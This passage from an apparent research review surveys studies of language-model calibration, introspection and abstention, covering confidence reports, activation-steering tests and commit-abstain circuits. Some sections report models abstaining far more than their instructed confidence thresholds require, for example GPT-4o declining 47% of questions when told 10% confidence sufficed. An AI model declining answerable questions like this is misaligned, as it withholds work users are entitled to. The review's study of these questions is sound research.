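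A quarter of the 200 questions were visibly unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually reported about 25% confidence on these and were, if anything, underconfident, because they guessed right more often than that. However, as with the SelfAware questions, models may recognise these questions as unknowable from their form alone.

Stated confidence is less reliable on questions that look ordinary but concern unfamiliar subjects. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on short factual questions from many languages and cultures. Most of the models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2-high had the best calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34 percentage points. The ECE was 39 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, and 59 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

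Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by using tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It also placed almost all its answers between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room for a confidence threshold to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

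Small models overstate their confidence the most. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probabilities. The gap was largest where token probabilities were spread out, a sign of uncertainty that the stated confidence did not reflect.

#### The effect of post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but increased ECE, computed from the probabilities of the answer options, by 13.1 points. Using the chat format, in which the model answers as an assistant, added another 2.7 points. The table gives the ECE for the larger model in each of three families, with the post-trained version in chat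 format:

| Model | Answer probabilities: base | Answer probabilities: post-trained | Stated percentage: base | Stated percentage: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| **Qwen3 30B** | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The stated percentages look especially bad partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, and only one was right. Unlike option probabilities, percentages stated separately don't have to add up to 100%. A model that reported 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their output probabilities. The comparison between the two signals thus depends on the method, but post-training increased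 the error with both in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment.

The Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested behaved much like Cacioli's flat model. Their stated confidence stayed near their average accuracy, so it looked well calibrated but poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among repeated answers had a worse ECE but separated them about twice as well.

### What would count as introspection

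One possible explanation for poor reports is that models have little access to their own states. Another is that they have access but do not report accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set out two conditions that a test must meet to demonstrate introspection in a strong sense:

1. **Privileged access:** the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
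2. **Second-order computation:** the report comes from a representation about another internal representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. When it classifies a film review as positive, it uses its hidden states but reports on the review, not on those states. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations exceed some size. The rule could be accurate without monitoring the model's state as such.

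Confidence tests often fail to separate a model's self-knowledge from its knowledge of the subject, as *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues. For example, a model that knows Australian geography can give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a low confidence rating whether it or someone else wrote the sentence.

A model can abstain without introspection in the strong sense. A mechanism that lowered stated confidence whenever recall failed would be useful even if nothing in the model represented the failure as its own. Privileged access matters more, because two models can receive the same question when only one has stored the answer, and a report that depends only on the question cannot show which one.

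### Reports about behaviour, grammar and temperature

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues report the best-known evidence for privileged access. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it used information missing from those records.

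Singh and colleagues accept that this could be privileged access, but note that the model may instead simulate its own response and then describe it, which would not require second-order computation. The advantage also came after fine-tuning and was often limited to simple tasks. Predicting its own answer is easier for a model than predicting whether that answer will be right, because correctness also depends on a fact about the world.

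In line with Binder's results, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's reports about itself predicted its behaviour less well than the average of other models' reports about it (0.24 compared with 0.35 on the study's measure). An average is less noisy than a single report, which could explain some of the gap, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked as well as asking about the model itself.

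*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) tested whether 21 open models could introspect about grammar and word prediction without special training. The researchers measured grammatical knowledge both by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and by asking it directly which was grammatical. If a model's answers came from privileged access to its own knowledge, they should agree more with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage. A model could therefore answer grammar questions well without using the probabilities it would itself assign.

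#### The dispute over temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They illustrated this with Google's Gemini models, one of which wrote a poem about elephants and claimed, when describing its creative process, to have read the poem aloud several times. They attributed this claim to imitation of human writers.

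They judged a second case more favourably. They asked a model whether its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is, was high or low. In one example, the model correctly inferred a low temperature from the consistency of its own responses. This met their definition because the temperature had affected the text, and the text had affected the model's report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, replied with an analogy. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report a fever correctly, but only by reading evidence that anyone else could read. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

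One study tested two GPT and two Gemini models. Whatever their actual temperature setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence. Their self-reports were no more accurate than another model's guesses from the same prompt and sentence, and neither were better than chance.

Song and colleagues have the better definition for abstention, since a model's report adds little if an outsider could infer the same thing with no more computation. But their result is less informative about factual knowledge, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network has no direct access to the setting. A failure to recall a fact happens inside the network, where a signal of it could in principle affect the report.

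### Tests that change internal states

Researchers can test a model's access to its internal states more directly by changing its activations and observing whether its report changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He found a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activations as it ran, and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about.

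*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an injected concept in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injection when there was none. In some successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey cautions that the model may still have invented the rest of its description.

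Later experiments also found that models can detect an injected concept, but often without identifying it correctly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer where they added the pattern, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections but correctly named the concept in at most 14% of trials. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. This suggests that the model could detect that something was unusual without having access to what it was.

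Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where detection worked best, the altered model reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials. Detection rates were higher, so this tendency does not explain the whole effect.

Singh and colleagues also tested four open models using prompts that pushed them towards a concept, without anyone altering their activations. The models often reported that a concept had been injected into their activations here too, even when instructed to distinguish injection from prompting. They were probably detecting an unusual state rather than interference with their activations. Ordinary ignorance may not seem unusual to a model, since guessing a birthday produces a familiar kind of sentence.

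Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test closer to factual knowledge. Its prompts contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations supported each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the contradicting one. A simple classifier given only the input representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% and 55%, so the model's success was not evidence of privileged access.

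#### Whether the reported state causes the report

Two studies from October 2026 examined the causes of accurate self-reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly assigned preferences, such as how much weight to give a washing machine's noise or price, which the training data never stated. The researchers then asked the model to report those weights in a separate conversation.

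The model learned to make the intended choices before it could describe them accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in self-report.

The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each model component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports thus seem to draw on some of the same internal information as the choices they describe, though the researchers tested this only for preferences they had trained into the models.

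Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that training a model on correct reports of its internal values does not guarantee that its reports depend on those values. They trained small models to report simple values, such as the activation of one neuron. The models reported accurately on new text, but when the researchers replaced the value with a different one, the reports often failed to follow it, especially for values in later layers. The models had learned to predict the value from other information that usually went with it, which the researchers call causal bypass. Training on altered values as well made the reports follow the actual value much more closely.

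Stated confidence could have the same weakness if it depends on how familiar a name is rather than on whether the model recalled the answer. Training on questions with known answers could strengthen that dependence.

### Whether a model predicts its own correctness best

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for only some tasks and is not reliable. The most important task for abstention is predicting whether an answer will be right. Researchers test for privileged access on this task by comparing a model's prediction about itself with another model's prediction from the same information.

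Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the predictor was shown the answer, Qwen was more accurate for both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers. The researchers then removed the answers so that this knowledge would help less. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

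These two figures are weaker evidence than they appear because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do about as well. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and without fine-tuning, but their predictions came from the probability of a "yes" token. They therefore tested the information available for a self-report rather than the confidence models state in ordinary use.

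Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The researchers then compared pairs of models, reasoning that if self-reports contain information about the particular model, the more confident of the two should tend to succeed where the other fails. On questions from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was only 0.037, and it disappeared for models of similar overall accuracy.

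They also asked selected models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies to predict success. They compared this with the average of one reply from each of the models tested, all speaking about their own abilities. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor:

| Questions | Model | Its own replies | All models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD (Wikipedia facts)** | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
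| **SQuAD (Wikipedia facts)** | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| **MMLU-Pro (many subjects)** | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| **LegalBench (law)** | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| **MATH (mathematics)** | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Averaging across models cancels some of their individual errors, so the consensus could do better even if each model had a little self-knowledge. The comparison of pairs tests self-knowledge more directly, and it showed almost none. But yes-or-no replies lose detail that a percentage might preserve.

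#### A small advantage on factual questions

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide privileged access. Models of similar size succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions, so information that predicts whether Llama will succeed usually helps predict whether Qwen will too, even if that information comes entirely from Llama's own memory.

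The researchers trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, using the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions where exactly one of the two models was right, it gave an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It gave no advantage in mathematics.

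Selecting these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal that the other model will succeed leads it to the wrong prediction. This may account for part of the 5%. But the effect could arise only if hidden states contain information about a particular model's success, so the result is still evidence that they do. It also agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' smaller experiment on two models.

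Together, these studies suggest that models have a little privileged information about their factual knowledge, but that their statements reflect almost none of it. The evidence for this information comes from probes on small models, while the clearest evidence that statements don't reflect it comes from larger models. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models and questions, so the results could also differ because the models do.

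#### What a null result means for abstention

Even if a model predicts its own correctness no better than another model does, its stated confidence can still be useful, because the general difficulty of a question often indicates whether the model will answer it correctly. But abstention based on that confidence would fail on questions that some models can answer and others can't.

Suppose two models each know 50 of 100 equally obscure facts, but not the same 50. If both base their confidence only on difficulty, both report 50% confidence on every fact. Each is perfectly calibrated, but it answers either all 100 questions or none, depending on the confidence threshold for answering, so whether it abstains on a question doesn't depend on whether it knows the answer.

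A null result would also remove the reason to prefer a model's self-report to an outside judge. Xiao and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. On MMLU, its predictions of whether Llama3-70B was correct had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama3-70B's own confidence. A model has no such record of its past performance unless someone supplies it.

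Models that reason before replying can also judge whether they can answer a question by trying to answer it. Moran and Whiting found that when these models were asked how confident they were about a mathematics question, they often responded by solving the problem. The researchers do not count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using an ability rather than assessing it. The distinction matters less for abstention, since a failed attempt is a good reason to decline. However, recalling a fact involves fewer steps that the model can check, and a model that makes the same factual error on every attempt will not detect it.

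## How uncertainty inside a model leads it to abstain

A model can have information about what it knows without using that information to decide whether to answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports an extreme case in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Before each model began to answer, its activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Yet in 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

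To show that a signal affects abstention, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They mostly do this by activation steering, the technique behind the "injected thought" tests. Itai and colleagues write the operation as:

*x*′ = *x* + *m* · *r*

Here *x* is the hidden state at one layer, *r* is a direction associated with abstention, and *m* is the strength. The model should abstain more when *m* is positive and less when it is negative.

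### Confidence and abstention in four models

The most detailed test of this kind is by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones. For example, one question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and its wrong options are a plausible researcher, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B took part in an experiment with four phases:

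1. The models chose among the four options and could not abstain. The researchers recorded their confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered the activations of Gemma, the only model used in this phase, while it answered.
4. The researchers told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

The researchers measured confidence in phase 1, so the option to abstain could not affect it. The first measure, calibrated confidence, is the probability of the chosen option after a correction for overconfidence. To make this correction, they divided the model's scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 other questions. For the second measure, stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer and asked it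 to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

#### Free abstention

In phase 2, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It told the models to abstain if no option was clearly correct. The implicit threshold in the table is the calibrated confidence at which a model abstained half the time.

| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Abstained in phase 2 | Implicit threshold |
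|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| **DeepSeek 671B** | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74% |
| **Qwen 80B** | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 68% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 38% |

The thresholds come from a logistic model of abstention:

Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · ease)))

Ease is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly. For Gemma, β₀ is 2.69, β₁ is −5.57 and β₂ is −0.84. On a question of average ease (0.66), Gemma would abstain about 61% of the time at 30% confidence and 23% at 60% confidence. The threshold for GPT-4o is less certain than the others, because the published coefficients for a fit that uses only confidence imply a threshold of about 56%.

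For GPT-4o, confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as any other predictor. The others were the question's ease, how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. This is evidence that the model did not abstain merely because a question looked hard. But all the predictors together explained little of why GPT-4o abstained on some questions and not others. The pseudo-R² was 0.14, where 0 means no better than assuming a constant abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

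The abstentions were also poorly targeted, even though they depended on confidence. GPT-4o gave 337 fewer right answers than in phase 1 and 229 fewer wrong ones, so roughly 60% of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been right, compared with 64% if it had abstained at random. For DeepSeek, the figures are about 66% and 68%.

#### Steering Gemma

Kumaran and colleagues made their steering vector in four steps:

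1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could abstain, and computed the gap between the probability of its best answer and the probability of abstaining.
2. They selected 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, balanced so that neither group favoured a particular option number.
3. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for each group, and subtracted the small-gap average from the large-gap average.
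4. They scaled the result to 3% of the typical size of the activations, multiplied it by 0.5 to 2, and added or subtracted it at one layer while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

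The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the steering's effect came from moving probability from the abstention option to the answers, and how much came from changing how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. Each unit of steering strength shifted probability towards the answers by 0.11, and each unit of that shift lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The first route accounted for 67% of the total effect and the second for 26%. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first route's share to 71%.

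The experiment shows that the vector affects abstention, but not that it represents confidence alone. The researchers built the vector from a gap that includes the probability of abstaining, so it may partly represent readiness to abstain. The mediation analysis can't separate the two because it explains abstentions by the change in the gap between the probabilities of the abstention option and the best answer. That gap already determines whether Gemma abstains, since Gemma gives whichever option has the highest probability.

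Steering also changed how often Gemma abstained far more than it changed its accuracy on the questions it answered. The share of questions answered ranged from 33.5% to 93%, but accuracy only fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

#### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the models had instructions to abstain if they were less than *T*% confident, with *T* ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Raising the threshold made the models abstain more often, and their confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions they would decline. For GPT-4o, the threshold and phase 1 confidence had almost equal effects on abstention.

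Leaving out a small adjustment for ease, the instructed threshold at which a model abstains half the time is:

*T*₅₀ = shift + scale · confidence

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so at 80% confidence its *T*₅₀ would be 80%.

| Model | Scale | Shift | *T*₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
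| **Qwen 80B** | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| **DeepSeek 671B** | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |

All four models were too cautious at this level of confidence. GPT-4o, for example, abstained half the time when it was 80% confident and the instructions required only 46% confidence to answer. DeepSeek gave its confidence and the threshold about equal weight, but its behaviour changed very gradually as the threshold rose. Under the fitted model, it would still abstain about 29% of the time when it was 80% confident and the threshold was 40%.

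The wording of the prompt also mattered. Gemma rarely abstained under the prompt used for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can combine a threshold with its confidence, but not that it usually does.

#### The influence of stated confidence

Stated confidence was less accurate than calibrated confidence in all four models. Its expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated confidence, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Stated confidence still helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence, even when they corrected the calibration of stated confidence. For DeepSeek in phase 4, the improvement in prediction was tiny.

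This part of the study is correlational, but Kumaran later tested the link by steering a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. He took a direction associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for calibrated confidence. The remaining direction still controlled abstention. A model may therefore decline questions partly because of a self-assessment that is only weakly related to whether its answer is right.

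Activations in Gemma 3 just before the answer predicted abstention well (AUROC 0.77), even after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence. The researchers could not identify what information beyond confidence the activations contained. It did not seem to be better knowledge of which answers were right, since the information about correctness that they could extract from the activations did not improve the prediction.

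These results come from old models, and from questions where a model can rule out options such as "Golden Gate" without knowing the answer. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding that confidence drives abstention applies to models that readily abstain when given the option. Llama may have had similar signals but, like the Polish models, hardly used them.

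### A default refusal that known names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from recognising a name to answering or declining. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that they labelled by the kinds of text that trigger them, and estimated how the features strengthen or suppress one another. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. For Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. The researchers' explanation has four steps:

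1. Any question put to the model in its role as an assistant activates "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. Once these are suppressed, features related to the subject, such as those for basketball, determine the answer.

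Experiments that changed the model's "known answer" features supported this account. When the researchers activated these features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed the features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made it decline to answer. When asked about a less well-known researcher, Josh Batson, the model declined without any intervention.

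This account is based on a few prompts and is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Entity recognition in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each feature by how often it was active on each group:

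*s* = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

The best features worked across all four types of entity. One was active on the real song "Yellow Submarine", and another, for unknown entities, on the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". The misspelling "Michael Joordan" also activated the feature for unknown entities.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

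Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training can connect an existing recognition signal to abstention. The Polish models could tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones but almost never declined to answer, perhaps partly because their post-training did not make that connection.

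The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. If the feature activates by mistake on a known name, it could therefore make facts harder to retrieve as well as making the model less likely to answer.

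The steering in these experiments was about twice the size of the model's normal activations, compared with at most 6% in Kumaran and colleagues' study. Steering random features at the same strength served as a control, but changes this large may still produce behaviour that would not occur naturally.

Brzezinka found a similar effect in Gemma 4 12B, the only model in that study that declined questions without intervention. Moving its activations along a single familiarity direction could override what the model knew, raising refusals about well-known subjects from 24% to 100% and lowering refusals about unknown ones from 73% to 0%.

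A similar problem appears when the answer should come from a supplied text. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) identified a direction that indicates whether the text contains the answer. Adding it at full strength made models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. A direction may separate the two kinds of question well when researchers measure it, but adding the same amount of it for every question mostly changes how willing the model is to answer.

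### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They started with the model's score for starting an answer minus its score for starting an abstention. This margin is positive when the score for answering is higher. Its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

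The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components:

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

Here κ is a small set of fixed terms, and each *v* is the contribution of one attention head or one MLP sublayer, a component that transforms the information held at each token. To find out which components matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They then set the gates in three steps:

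1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued while adding pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed were labelled as promoting abstention.
3. They returned to the result of step 1 and added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open were labelled as promoting commitment, meaning giving an answer.

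In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the components found in this way made up 2.0% to 11.8% of the total. Those that promote commitment tended to come earlier. Counting from the first layer, they outnumbered components that promote abstention by more than two to one at 60–70% of the way through the layers, and the two totals became nearly equal only in the last layers. The researchers conclude that a model builds up a preference for answering, and that later signals for abstention are often too weak to reverse it.

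The interventions partly support this explanation. With the abstention components amplified up to threefold, models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with a thousandfold amplification, models still answered some unanswerable questions. Amplifying the commitment components tenfold, by contrast, nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

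Removing the abstention components made models answer more often, as expected. But removing the commitment components also made them answer more often, and it made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. This may be because a component counts as promoting commitment if it raises the margin more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so it may also help to lower the margin when there is no answer.

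The circuit also contained information that was lost in the final margin. A small classifier trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. It reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier of the same size trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only about 69%, so training alone does not account for the gain.

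This finding differs from the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and recognition switches it off. The models may work differently, but the tests also differed. Anthropic's researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar names, while Nguyen and colleagues compared answerable and unanswerable questions. Neither result shows that all models abstain in the same way.

### Access to the answer or familiarity with the subject

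Abstention based on familiarity fails on hard questions about well-known subjects. The question about Karpathy suggests that the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku has this weakness. The features in *Do I Know This Entity?* are also too coarse to track individual facts, because the paper selected them by whether the model knew something about an entity and measured them at the entity's name.

The largest of the Polish models recognised famous athletes almost perfectly, but under strict grading its answers were fully correct for only 19 of 42. Under more lenient grading the number was 33. Post-training that connected recognition to abstention would stop the model from inventing facts about unknown athletes, but it would do little to prevent errors about famous ones.

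Familiarity depends on more than fame, however. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two candidate scientists, one right and one wrong. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if they were drawn to famous names. One GPT model's error rate was 8.2% in these cases and 13.5% in the others. The study attributes the errors to more specific associations, such as between a scientist and an institution or award. A signal based on such associations would be more closely related to the fact in question than name recognition, but it could still support a false answer.

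In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma's confidence seems to depend on more than the subject of the question. Its activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, contained almost no information about its later confidence. The confidence signal arose as the model processed the options. But the signal could still reflect how familiar an option looks, and Gemma's abstentions were poorly targeted, which suggests that the signal was only loosely related to knowing the answer.

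Some of the questions used to test the commit-abstain circuit lacked a document needed to answer them, so the circuit responds to access to information in this limited sense. But these tests, like those of the margin, give little evidence about cases where a fact is missing from the model's weights.

A stricter test would ask about two facts concerning the same person, one the model can recall and one it can't. A mechanism that depends only on the name would respond the same way to both questions. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that might distinguish the two cases. Its activation at the end of the question predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, and it was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is unknown. But they found it using only questions the model had answered, so the signal had not been enough to make the model abstain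 in those cases.

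## Whether models abstain at the level of certainty they are told to require

A model should be more certain before it answers questions where a mistake would do more harm. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up elevator weight limit does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. A user or developer can state the required certainty in the prompt, but models may follow such instructions only loosely. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when told it needed to be only 10% confident to answer.

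### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · (−*L*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when *p* is above the threshold *t*:

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

The rule of answering only when confidence is above a threshold goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so a model should always guess.

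With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, which is worse than the 0 it would score by answering none. If it had answered only the 50 questions it was most confident about and got 45 right, it would have scored 45 − 3 × 5 = 30.

A reward for abstaining can replace the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, the threshold is again *t*. With a reward of 0.75, the model that answers all 100 questions earns 60 points, and a model that always abstains earns 75. Subtracting *t* from the score per question and dividing by 1 − *t* converts it to the penalty scale. The score of the model that answers everything becomes (0.60 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −0.6 per question, or −60 per 100 questions, as before.

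### Stating the rule in the question

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Benchmarks for language models can too, but the penalty can't affect what a model does unless the model is told about it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state its scoring rule, a format they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

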